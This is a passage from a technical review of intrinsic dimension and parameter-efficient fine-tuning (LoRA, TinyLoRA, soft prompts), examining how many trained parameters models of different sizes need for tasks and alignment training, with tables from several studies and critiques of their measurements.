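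The exception is BERT on MRPC under the layer-unaware method, where d₉₀ rises from 1,861 to 2,493. This rise and the smallest falls deserve little weight. Many neighbouring values in the table (774, 896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389, 1,608, 1,861) are about 16% apart, which suggests that the search moved in steps of that size. If so, BERT's rise on MRPC is two steps, and RoBERTa's layer-aware fall on QQP, from 896 to 774, is one. Large falls, such as BERT's sevenfold drop on QQP, are harder to dismiss.

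Pretraining made a difference of similar size. RoBERTa uses almost the same architecture as BERT but had much more pretraining. RoBERTa-Base has lower layer-aware values than BERT-Large on both tasks, even though it has less than half as many parameters.

### The fall during pretraining, and across model families

To test the effect of pretraining directly, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps, they measured the layer-aware d₉₀ on six classification tasks, searching between 100 and 4 million dimensions. The d₉₀ fell steadily on all six, even though the model never saw those tasks in pretraining. Easy tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, had a lower d₉₀ throughout than ANLI, an entailment test designed to be hard for such models.

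The target at each checkpoint was 90% of the score that full fine-tuning could reach from that checkpoint. Later checkpoints scored higher after full fine-tuning, so their targets were higher, but they needed fewer dimensions to reach them.

The ideal experiment on model size would repeat the same pretraining at many sizes. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources for this, so they measured existing models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and XLNet. On MRPC, d₉₀ fell as the number of parameters rose, and they report the same trend on other datasets. Among models with around 100 million parameters, however, d₉₀ also varied greatly with the pretraining method, and RoBERTa had the lowest values.

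A geometric account of random subspaces suggests why both model size and pretraining might matter. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) describes the region of low loss as wide in most directions and narrow in a few, so training in a random subspace only has to be accurate along the narrow ones. In the paper's quadratic approximation, the number of dimensions needed depends on how steeply the loss curves in each direction, how far the starting weights are from a solution, and whether that distance lies along steep or flat directions.

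Pretraining could therefore lower d₉₀ by moving the starting weights closer to a solution, or by flattening the loss around them. The first fits well with elicitation, because a model that can almost do a task should start near a solution. But d₉₀ is a single number, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

Low intrinsic dimension may also help to explain why small datasets can be enough. For a model trained inside a d-dimensional subspace on m examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a bound of the form

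test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

The bound does not depend on the total number of parameters. With m fixed, going from RoBERTa-Base's intrinsic dimension of 896 on MRPC to RoBERTa-Large's 207 roughly halves the last term. The bound covers only models trained in the subspace, so it does not directly apply to full fine-tuning, LoRA or soft prompts.

### The argument for lightweight alignment

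It is tempting to go straight from these measurements to a conclusion about adapters. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, reason that larger models should need fewer trainable parameters because their intrinsic dimension is lower. Extended to alignment, the argument has three premises:

1. Larger pretrained models have a lower intrinsic dimension.
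2. If the intrinsic dimension is low, a small trained module is enough.
3. Alignment training resembles the tasks on which researchers have measured intrinsic dimension.

If all three hold, a small adapter or soft prompt should be enough to align a large model, even if it falls short on a small one. The evidence for the three is uneven.

### Do larger models have a lower intrinsic dimension?

Every d₉₀ in the BERT and RoBERTa table is an upper bound, because a better subspace than a random one may reach the same score with fewer dimensions. Two upper bounds can therefore be in a different order from the true values. If the true value on MRPC were 500 for both BERT models, the measured 1,608 and 1,037 would differ only because random projections work better on the larger model. In practice, adding one scale per layer reversed the order of these two models.

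*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, a 2023 paper, built a better subspace than a random one from the paths that weights take during full fine-tuning. It combined one saved model from each of several tasks into a shared subspace of just eight dimensions. A subspace built from fine-tuned models contains those models by construction, so the small number is less surprising than it sounds. Still, the result shows how much a random projection can overstate the number of directions needed once somebody knows where the solutions are.

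The measured intrinsic dimension depends on the training procedure as well as the model. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that a subspace may contain a solution that gradient descent fails to find, for instance because the learning rate is wrong. In the paper's experiments, networks pruned to their largest weights and then retrained often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than random subspaces needed.

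The comparison across families has a different weakness, since the models differed in their data, training objective and length of pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models have lower values after a fixed number of pretraining updates, but they did not hold the number of updates fixed in this comparison. Their RoBERTa-Base experiment shows that pretraining lowers d₉₀ at constant size, so better pretraining of the larger models could explain part of the trend. The comparisons within BERT and within RoBERTa avoid most of this problem, but they cover only two pairs of models and two similar tasks.

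More recent measurements give mixed results. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured intrinsic dimension with LoRA rather than random projections. They trained Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the rank and the matrices that LoRA changed. The intrinsic dimension was the smallest number of LoRA parameters that reached a set training accuracy. They repeated this for 14 ways of writing out the solutions, six of which are shown here:

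| Form of the training solutions | 1B model (millions of parameters) | 4B model (millions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| Explanation of one or two sentences | 1.03 | 3.92 |
| Free explanation from a 27B Gemma model | 7.34 | 2.05 |
| Plan followed by a solution | 7.34 | 2.05 |
| Long explanation from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.45 | 2.55 |
| Terse, equation-style working | 31.45 | 532.81 |

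The 4B model had a lower intrinsic dimension than the 1B model for five of the 14 forms of reasoning and a higher one for nine. Prasad and colleagues conclude that larger models compress effective forms of reasoning more efficiently, but this conclusion takes into account the 4B model's much harder target of 63.0% training accuracy, against 24.3% for the 1B model. Their leading example, the executable program, needed slightly more parameters on the 4B model.

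The measurements are also coarse. On the 1B model, 11 of the 14 forms share three values: 1.03, 7.34 and 31.45 million. The difference between 1.03 and 1.49 million means little, though the sharp rise for terse working is probably real. For training data that is hard to fit, extra model size may not reduce the number of parameters needed.

### From a random subspace to a soft prompt or LoRA

A developer could not use even a reliable d₉₀ to decide how large an adapter should be. Each number in θ_d can change every weight in the model, whereas a soft prompt changes none and LoRA changes only the matrices it is attached to, by an update of limited rank. A random direction, reshaped into a weight matrix, almost always has full rank, so even a one-dimensional subspace contains changes that a rank-8 LoRA cannot make. But LoRA has the advantage that its directions are learned in training, while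 those of a random subspace are fixed from the start.

Prasad and colleagues note that any lightweight method gives an upper bound on intrinsic dimension. If a LoRA with 100,000 parameters reaches the target, the intrinsic dimension is at most 100,000. The inference does not work in reverse, so a d₉₀ of 207 does not mean that a LoRA with 207 parameters would reach the target.

The lightweight methods nearly always have more parameters than d₉₀. On RoBERTa-Large, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, rank-1 LoRA on the query and value matrices has 98,304 parameters, about 475 times the layer-aware value for MRPC. TinyLoRA, a later variant, can use far fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. Even a one-token soft prompt has 1,024 parameters. If only the number of parameters mattered, LoRA and soft prompts should both do well on this model.

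In Liu and colleagues' BoolQ experiments, prompt tuning failed on RoBERTa-Large but partly worked on BERT-Large, even though RoBERTa-Large has a much lower intrinsic dimension (d₉₀) on MRPC and QQP. The comparison is indirect because the tasks differ, but it is good evidence that a low d₉₀ is not enough to make prompt tuning work.

Qin and colleagues came closer to the relevant question by looking for a small subspace of soft prompts rather than of weights. They used BART-Base, a model with 139 million parameters, and 120 language tasks with 16 or 32 training examples each. They trained a separate 100-token prompt, with 76,800 parameters, for each task. They then trained a network on the prompts from 100 of the tasks to compress each prompt into a short list of numbers and expand it again. Finally, they froze the expanding half of the network and adapted the model to a task by training only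 the short list.

Tuning 250 numbers in the learned subspace reached 97% of prompt tuning's performance on the original 100 tasks, using new training examples, and 83% on the 20 tasks left out. These percentages are ratios of scores, not recovery fractions, and prompt tuning was slightly worse than full fine-tuning in this setting. Random subspaces also worked with enough dimensions, but the learned one did much better with far fewer.

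The 250 numbers also depend on a great deal of earlier training. The sizes that Qin and colleagues give imply that the frozen network that expands these numbers has about 59 million weights, all trained on the first 100 tasks. The result therefore shows that many tasks share structure that a model can learn once and reuse, but not that 250 parameters are enough for a task without such a network.

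Their results on size do not support the first premise. When they repeated the experiment on BART-Large, performance with 5 or 10 trained numbers was clearly worse than on BART-Base. They suspect that good subspaces are harder to find in larger models. That explanation is consistent with the theory, but developers can benefit only from a subspace that training can find.

The term "intrinsic dimension" has other meanings, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) estimates a low dimension for the space of soft prompts on seven GLUE tasks, but it bases this estimate on the geometry of randomly drawn prompts, not on the number of directions needed to reach a score. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) covers 58 models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, a much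 wider range than any study of d₉₀. But it measures how many directions the activity inside the feed-forward layers takes up, which is weak evidence of how many parameters a developer has to train.

### Does alignment resemble the tasks measured?

MRPC asks for one of two labels. An aligned model has to write suitable answers to an open-ended range of requests, and to refuse some of them. Qin and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that results carry over from one kind of task to the other. They learned one subspace from classification tasks only and another from other tasks, most of which involved writing text. With 250 trained numbers, the average scores on new tasks were:

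| Tasks used to find the subspace | New tasks | Score in the subspace | Score with ordinary prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Classification | 35.0 | 50.9 |
| Classification | Other | 7.4 | 25.7 |
| Other | Other | 24.2 | 28.0 |
| Other | Classification | 15.8 | 49.0 |

The subspace found on classification tasks kept most of prompt tuning's score on new classification tasks but lost most of it on generation tasks, and the subspace found on generation tasks did the reverse. The directions useful for choosing a label evidently differ from those a model needs for writing text. A low intrinsic dimension on classification is therefore poor evidence about how many directions text generation needs, though this result does not show that it needs more.

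No published study seems to have measured d₉₀ for preference optimisation or safety training. Prasad and colleagues' study is the nearest recent one, since it trains models on written responses, and its results depend heavily on the quality of those responses. On the 4B model, training on short explanations needed 3.92 million LoRA parameters. When half of the explanations led to wrong answers, the figure rose to 2.7 billion. Preference data also contains contradictory examples, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better. If these examples have a similar effect, the intrinsic dimension of alignment may depend as much on the dataset as on the base model.

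Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning improves a model by changing its weights along a small number of directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) analysed how weights changed when every parameter was trained. A few directions of the change captured almost all of the improvement in reasoning, and a rank-1 part contributed the most. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, needed a higher rank. This suggests that the number of directions needed may differ between alignment by rewards and alignment by demonstrations. But the rewards here were for reasoning, and the researchers identified the directions only after full training. A rank-1 change to a large matrix also takes thousands of numbers to describe, so the result is not comparable to a d₉₀ of 207.

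Research on where alignment takes place inside a model provides even less direct evidence. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) cites work by Anthropic suggesting that preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness may occupy distinct subspaces of a model's internal representations. Even if those subspaces are small, training may still need to adjust many parameters to produce the right behaviour.

Measuring d₉₀ for alignment would also require a different target. In the classification experiments, the model starts with an untrained classifier and scores near chance, but in alignment the base model may already do fairly well. Suppose a large base model answers 57% of questions truthfully, rising to 60% with full fine-tuning. The usual target, 90% of the final score, is 54%, so its d₉₀ is zero. A small model that goes from 30% to 50% has a target of 45%, which requires most of that improvement. The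 measured d₉₀ would therefore fall with model size even if the remaining improvement were just as hard to achieve. Setting the target at 90% of the improvement would avoid this.

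## How many trained parameters models of different sizes need

Intrinsic dimension is only an indirect guide to adapter size. It is more direct to train different numbers of parameters on models of different sizes and see how many are needed to approach full fine-tuning. Su and colleagues did this on language tasks, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did it on mathematics in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Both groups conclude that larger models need fewer trained parameters, but how well this holds depends on the target score, the model family and the kind of training.

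### Differences between methods on small and large models

Su and colleagues began by comparing prompt tuning, bias-only tuning, bottleneck adapters and LoRA, each in its original design. They used BERT, T5 and BLOOM, a multilingual family that predicts text from left to right. Their 11 tasks covered sentiment, entailment, paraphrase, question answering and summarisation, although BERT, whose output has a fixed length, took only the first three kinds. The standard deviation of the methods' average scores fell in every family:

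| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Spread, smallest | Spread, largest | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Small | Large | 5.08 | 2.65 | 48% |
| BLOOM | 560 million | 7.1 billion | 3.46 | 2.50 | 28% |
| T5 | 77 million | 11.1 billion | 2.75 | 1.72 | 37% |

This supports the view that the choice of method matters less on a large model, but it is weaker evidence about the gap with full fine-tuning, because several methods can score similarly and all still do worse than full fine-tuning. Scores also bunch together near a test's maximum score.

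The learning rates may have widened the spread on small models. Every method on BERT was trained at 0.0003, and the highest rate available on T5 was 0.01, whereas Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts at 0.3. Prompt tuning may have done badly on the small models partly because the rate was too low. If larger models tolerate a poor learning rate better, as T5-XXL tolerated other changes of set-up, that alone would make the spread shrink with size.

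### Trainable parameters in arbitrary positions

The four standard methods differ in where they act and in how many parameters they train. To separate these two factors, Su and colleagues built a general method that can place trainable weights anywhere in the model. It can add a weight to a layer's output, join weights to a hidden state or a layer, or insert a small module between layers, so the four methods are special cases of it.

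They then set the number of trained parameters to match one of the four methods, chose their positions at random, and repeated this with different random seeds. They tested on three classification tasks: SST-2 (sentiment), RTE (entailment) and MRPC (paraphrase). At each of the four parameter counts, the positions affected the score less on the larger model of each family.

The larger models also had more trained parameters, however, because each budget followed what the standard method would use on that model:

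| Budget copied from | T5-Small | T5-XXL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 51,000 | 410,000 | 8 |
| Bias-only tuning | 120,000 | 2.5 million | 21 |
| LoRA | 230,000 | 6.3 million | 27 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 800,000 | 19 million | 24 |

Position may therefore matter less on T5-XXL because there were plenty of trained parameters wherever they were placed. Su and colleagues give a similar explanation, that all four parameter budgets on T5-XXL exceed the number needed to match full fine-tuning. A cleaner test would give both models the same budget, small enough that neither could match full fine-tuning at every position.

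### One threshold falls with size and another rises

The researchers next varied the number of trained parameters on the same three tasks and found two thresholds. Below the low threshold, the model does no better than chance. Just above it, the score jumps to 80% to 90% of what full fine-tuning achieves. At the high threshold, the model almost matches full fine-tuning.

The high threshold was lower on the larger model for every task and every family. This is the most direct evidence in the study that larger models need fewer trained parameters, though Su and colleagues present it in graphs and do not list the values. They do list the low thresholds, as ranges:

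| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 400 to 1,600 | 800 to 3,200 |
| BLOOM | "8,200 to 4,100" | 8,200 to 41,000 |
| T5 | 800 to 7,900 | 7,900 to 8,500 |

The paper describes the low threshold as somewhat higher on larger models. It doubles for BERT, while for T5 the bottom of the range rises tenfold and the top barely changes. The paper gives the range for the smaller BLOOM model with the larger number first. If the two numbers were swapped by mistake, BLOOM's threshold also rises with size, but if the second number should be 41,000, the two BLOOM models have identical ranges.

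The chance baseline also differs between model families. BERT chooses between two labels, so chance is 50%. BLOOM and T5 have to write the label, and Su and colleagues set chance at 0%. For these two families, the low threshold is the point where the model starts to write valid answers. Lester and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when mid-sized T5 models never learned to produce a label. A wider model may need more trained parameters to pass this threshold because each of its hidden states is longer.

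The effect of size therefore depends on how close to full fine-tuning the developer wants to get. A larger model may need slightly more trained parameters to give a usable answer, but it needs fewer to gain the last 10% or 20% of the score. Su and colleagues attribute the fall in the high threshold to the lower intrinsic dimension of larger models, which they did not measure.

When the researchers reused parameters trained on one task for another without further training, the results were generally good if the tasks were of the same type and poor if they were not. This was true of both small and large models. An adapter that is sufficient for one narrow task may therefore help little with alignment training.

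### TinyLoRA

The thresholds for classification are in the hundreds or thousands of trained parameters. Ordinary LoRA cannot train so few on a modern model, since even at rank 1 it trains about 3 million parameters on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to remove this lower limit.

They started from LoRA-XS, an earlier variant that reuses the structure of the frozen weights. A singular value decomposition approximates each weight matrix as

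W ≈ USVᵀ

The r columns of V are the input directions to which the matrix responds most strongly, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and S holds the strength of each pair. LoRA-XS freezes all three and trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

W′ = W + USRVᵀ

TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training changes only the u numbers in v. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments because keeping more directions made the results worse.

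Sharing reduces the count further. A model with n layers and m adapted matrices per layer needs nmu parameters if every matrix has its own v. If n_tie matrices share each v, the total is

nmu / n_tie

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so even one parameter per matrix (u = 1) would take 560 parameters without sharing. If all the matrices share one v, a single parameter is enough to change the whole model. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, so an adapter with 13 parameters has about one for every 15 matrices. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, but using them also requires the base model and the random matrices.

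Such small updates also have a theoretical use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because a mathematical guarantee about performance on new problems is tight enough to be informative only when the update is extremely compact.

### Recovery on the 3B and 7B models

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, GRPO scores several of the model's answers, giving 1 if correct and 0 if not, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, which many of the earlier comparisons did not do.

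Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their peak performance, both in number and as a share of the model. The smallest adapters improved only the larger models. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained ones for many tasks.

A target of 95% of peak performance, like d₉₀, favours models that start close to their peak. In the paper's main table, the 7B model scores 88.2 on GSM8K before training and 91.7 after full fine-tuning, so its target would be 87.1, which it passes without training. The 3B model goes from 76.0 to 87.0, so it must gain more than six points to reach its target of 82.7.

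The recovery fraction is a fairer measure. The fractions below are calculated from the table's averages over six mathematics tests. Full fine-tuning raised the average from 32.7 to 48.0 on the 3B model and from 40.3 to 55.2 on the 7B model.

| Parameters, 3B model | Average | Recovery | Parameters, 7B model | Average | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.1 | 29% | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 63 | 39.9 | 47% | 49 | 49.6 | 62% |
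| 252 | 45.0 | 80% | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 504 | 46.1 | 88% | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 8,064 | 45.2 | 82% | 6,272 | 53.8 | 91% |
| 129,024 | 46.9 | 93% | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |

The larger model does better at every adapter size, but the difference is large only below about 100 trained parameters. With a few hundred, both models recover at least 80% of the improvement.

Two small tests contribute a lot to the difference at the top of the table. AIME24 has 30 competition problems and AMC23 has 40, yet each counts as much towards the average as GSM8K, which has 1,319. Without these two tests, training 13 parameters recovers 53% on the 7B model, and training 16 recovers 34% on the 3B model.

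Pretraining can matter as much as size. The same table includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with additional pretraining on mathematical text. Training 196 parameters recovered 29% of the improvement on this model, compared with 87% on the ordinary 7B model.

### Rewards and demonstrations

The results with so few parameters come from reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues also trained the 7B model on GSM8K's written solutions, which is supervised training on demonstrations. From a starting accuracy of 76%, the results were:

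| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters. According to the researchers, this is because a model learning from demonstrations has to store many details that have nothing to do with being correct, whereas a reward carries little information beyond whether the answer was right.

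The comparison changes both the training signal and the source of the text. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model trained on its own answers, while in the supervised runs it imitated solutions in an unfamiliar style. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might give different results. Testing this would show how much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the reward. It would also be useful for alignment, where demonstrations rarely come from the model itself.

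Supervised training of a tiny, 13-parameter adapter still gained seven points, nearly half of the 15 points gained with reinforcement learning.

### Doubts about the starting scores

The size of these gains depends on the score before training, and the paper gives conflicting figures for it. The 7B model starts at 76% in the GSM8K experiments but at 88.2% in the main table. A final score of 91% is a gain of 15 points from the lower figure but about three from the higher one. The 3B model starts at 76.0 in the main table but below 60 in another experiment. Different prompts or answer formats could explain some of these differences.

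The main table also combines results from two studies. Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from Zeng and colleagues (2025), who applied reinforcement learning to base models, and added their own results for the small adapters. Any difference in how the two studies evaluated models would distort the recovery fractions.

The table may also name the wrong 7B model, which would be a more serious mismatch. It lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions without further training, and on the same six tests the plain base model averaged 40.6 and the Instruct version 51.4. The table's untrained average is 40.3, close to the plain base model's.

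If the untrained score belongs to the base model and the adapter results to the Instruct version, training the 13 parameters may not have improved the model at all, since the resulting average of 50.1 is slightly below what Kulkarni and colleagues measured for the Instruct version with no further training. If every row describes the base model and only the label is wrong, the 66% recovery is still valid. The published scores do not show which is true, so the 66% figure is provisional. The 3B results draw on the same outside source and may have the same problem.

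If the starting models were Instruct versions, the experiments are weaker evidence about alignment from scratch, because earlier training would already have taught these models to follow instructions and write out their reasoning. The 13 parameters would only be adjusting that behavior.

### A partial replication

Kulkarni and colleagues ran TinyLoRA on ten models, mainly to compare GRPO with a search method that needs no gradients. They shared one v across all matrices and set the learning rate by a formula, so their experiment is not an exact replication. It does include a better-controlled test of size, in which four Qwen2.5 models trained on the same data, the MATH set of competition problems. These are the GRPO results on MATH-500, a test of 500 such problems:

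| Model | Sampled accuracy before | Gain, 4 parameters | Gain, 16 parameters | Greedy accuracy before | Greedy gain, 16 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 28.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 7.5 | 14.8 | 64.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.5 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 47.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.9 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 64.2 | 4.1 |

Sampled accuracy is measured when the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and greedy accuracy when it always picks the most likely token. The larger model gained more sampled accuracy in both pairs, which supports the size trend that Morris and colleagues reported. The trend is inconsistent for greedy accuracy, where the smaller of the two Math models gained more.

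The untrained models do much better with greedy decoding than with sampling, so a tiny adapter could raise sampled accuracy simply by making the model sample its most likely tokens more often. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. After training on harder MATH problems, an adapter with 256 parameters brought its sampled accuracy on MATH-500 to 60.4%, below the 64.0% that the untrained model reached with greedy decoding. LoRA with 81 million parameters reached 72.0%. The smallest adapters may therefore have elicited abilities the model already had, while going further took a much larger adapter.

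The gap between sampled and greedy accuracy was 19.5 points for the 1.5B model and 20.5 for the 7B model, so both had about the same amount to gain from closing it. Yet training four parameters improved the 1.5B model's accuracy by less than one point, which a lack of room for improvement does not explain.

More frequent rewards did not make a tiny adapter much more effective on the 1.5B model. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so the adapter's small effect could have been due to the model rarely being right. But Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the model on easier problems, where it succeeded about 31% of the time and only 36% of groups had identical rewards. Training four parameters on these problems raised its sampled accuracy by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH-500.

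Model family made an even bigger difference than size. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama to reach the same performance. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case a few trained parameters could be helping it recall solutions. Larger models tend to remember more of their training data, so recall could also explain part of the size trend.

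Kulkarni and colleagues found that training four or fewer parameters changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.9 points. Llama and Mistral could have improved much more, since rank-32 LoRA raised their greedy accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points. The gradient-free search did little better than GRPO, which suggests that TinyLoRA's few random directions contained no good solution for these models. Having 7 or 8 billion parameters in the base model evidently doesn't guarantee that a tiny adapter will work.

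A small model can also improve a lot with very few trained parameters if its problem is simple. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gradient-free search raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by 27.3 points with just two trained parameters. Part of the gain came from stopping the endless repetition that had spoiled many of the model's answers. The number of trained parameters a model needs thus depends on what has to change.

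Both studies of TinyLoRA used only mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing. The same caution applies to alignment, where responses are harder to score.

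## How much information alignment training asks an adapter to store

Morris and colleagues argue that tiny adapters succeed in reinforcement learning because a reward carries so little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, develops this idea into a general account of when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The paper's two conditions are that LoRA covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and that the adapter's capacity exceeds the amount of information in the training data.

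### When LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. For supervised training, they made one pass through Tulu 3 (instruction-following demonstrations) and part of OpenThoughts3 (worked reasoning). They scored the models by log loss because it gives cleaner trends than grading generated answers.

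At high ranks, LoRA's learning curve nearly matched that of full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This is consistent with small adapters running out of capacity. They kept learning after that point, but less efficiently.

On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, a difference the researchers think may be random variation. There was no consistent penalty for the small model, though the comparison covered only two datasets.

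Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the difference in loss grew with batch size, and a higher rank did not reduce it, so a shortage of capacity cannot be the cause. The researchers suspect that the product BA is harder to optimise than a full matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can often avoid the problem by using them.

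Adapter placement mattered even when parameter counts were similar. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 LoRA on the attention matrices alone (about 250 million parameters) did worse than rank-128 LoRA on the feed-forward matrices (about 240 million). Many earlier studies followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only attention, so part of the gap they measured may come from placement.

In the same experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning across 14 Llama and Qwen models, and this ratio did not change with model width. This eases one of the earlier worries about learning rates, because a comparison that tunes both methods at one size and then scales both rates by the same factor should not create a false size trend. The learning-rate sweep did not cover soft prompts.

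In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The researchers mainly tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its math performance. Larger runs with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of problems, gave similar results.

### Counting the bits

A model that gives a token probability P needs −log₂ P bits to encode it. Adding up these bits over the first pass through a dataset gives an upper bound on the number needed to memorise the dataset. Thinking Machines Lab says this is usually around 1 bit per token, so a million tokens of demonstrations contain at most about a million bits. For an adapter's capacity, the company uses an earlier estimate that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter.

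In policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO, each response y to a prompt x is one episode and contributes an update of the form

G = Adv · ∇ log π(y|x)

Adv, the advantage, measures how far the reward is above or below the average for that prompt. The gradient depends on the model and on the response it happened to produce, and would be the same under any reward. Everything the update conveys about the reward function R therefore comes through Adv:

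I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

I is the information that G gives about R, H is entropy, and B is the number of values Adv can take. For a right-or-wrong reward, the company counts about 1 bit per episode. The bound does not depend on model size.

In the company's example, a MATH run with 10,000 problems and 32 responses to each provides at most one bit per response, or 320,000 bits in total. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, almost 10 times the number of bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million episodes, which would provide at most about 5.3 million bits, so the company predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the model's results too.

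The bound is an upper limit on how much information could reach the model, and better behaviour may require much less. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters can store only 208 bits. The bound also applies only to methods that give one reward per response. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a critique of its finished attempt and uses it to score every token of new attempts, so the amount of information grows with the response's length. On the capacity account, such training could require a higher rank.

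### An alignment dataset in bits

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much information alignment training requires an adapter to store. Suppose a developer has 50,000 prompts, responses average 400 tokens, each token contains 1 bit, and each trained parameter stores 2 bits. These four figures are assumptions. The adapter sizes come from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026), which lists the same 3 million parameters for rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B and 550,000 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

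| Training data | Information | Parameters needed | Rank, 0.5B model | Rank, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per prompt | 20 million bits | 10 million | 19 | 4 |
| One preference pair per prompt, counting only the choice | 50,000 bits | 25,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One preference pair per prompt, counting the text of both responses | 40 million bits | 20 million | 37 | 7 |

The true figure for preference pairs should lie between the last two rows. An annotator's choice between two responses provides at most 1 bit. But direct preference optimisation also changes the probability of the tokens in both responses, so the model may learn facts and phrasing from them. If the model generated the responses itself, it can learn little from their text, and the lower figure is more realistic.

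Disagreement among annotators makes each label less informative without making it easier to memorise. The entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If annotators pick the worse response a quarter of the time at random, each choice gives at most 1 − H(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits of information about which response is really better. Memorising the choices, including the mistakes, can take up to one bit per choice.

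If only the choices count, rank-1 LoRA on the half-billion-parameter model has 22 times as many parameters as it needs. Limited storage is therefore unlikely to be why a small model responds poorly to preference training.

### Measuring capacity directly

Tan and colleagues tested how much an adapter can store by training it to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which makes exactly 704 bits. The sequences contain no patterns to learn, so if the trained model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from memorisation. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the results after long training were:

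| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, attention and feed-forward | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 1, attention and feed-forward | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The estimate of 2 bits per parameter is therefore reasonable for LoRA. The advantage of feed-forward layers appears even when there is nothing meaningful to learn. The soft prompt stored about a sixteenth as much as a LoRA of similar size, though this comes from a single run.

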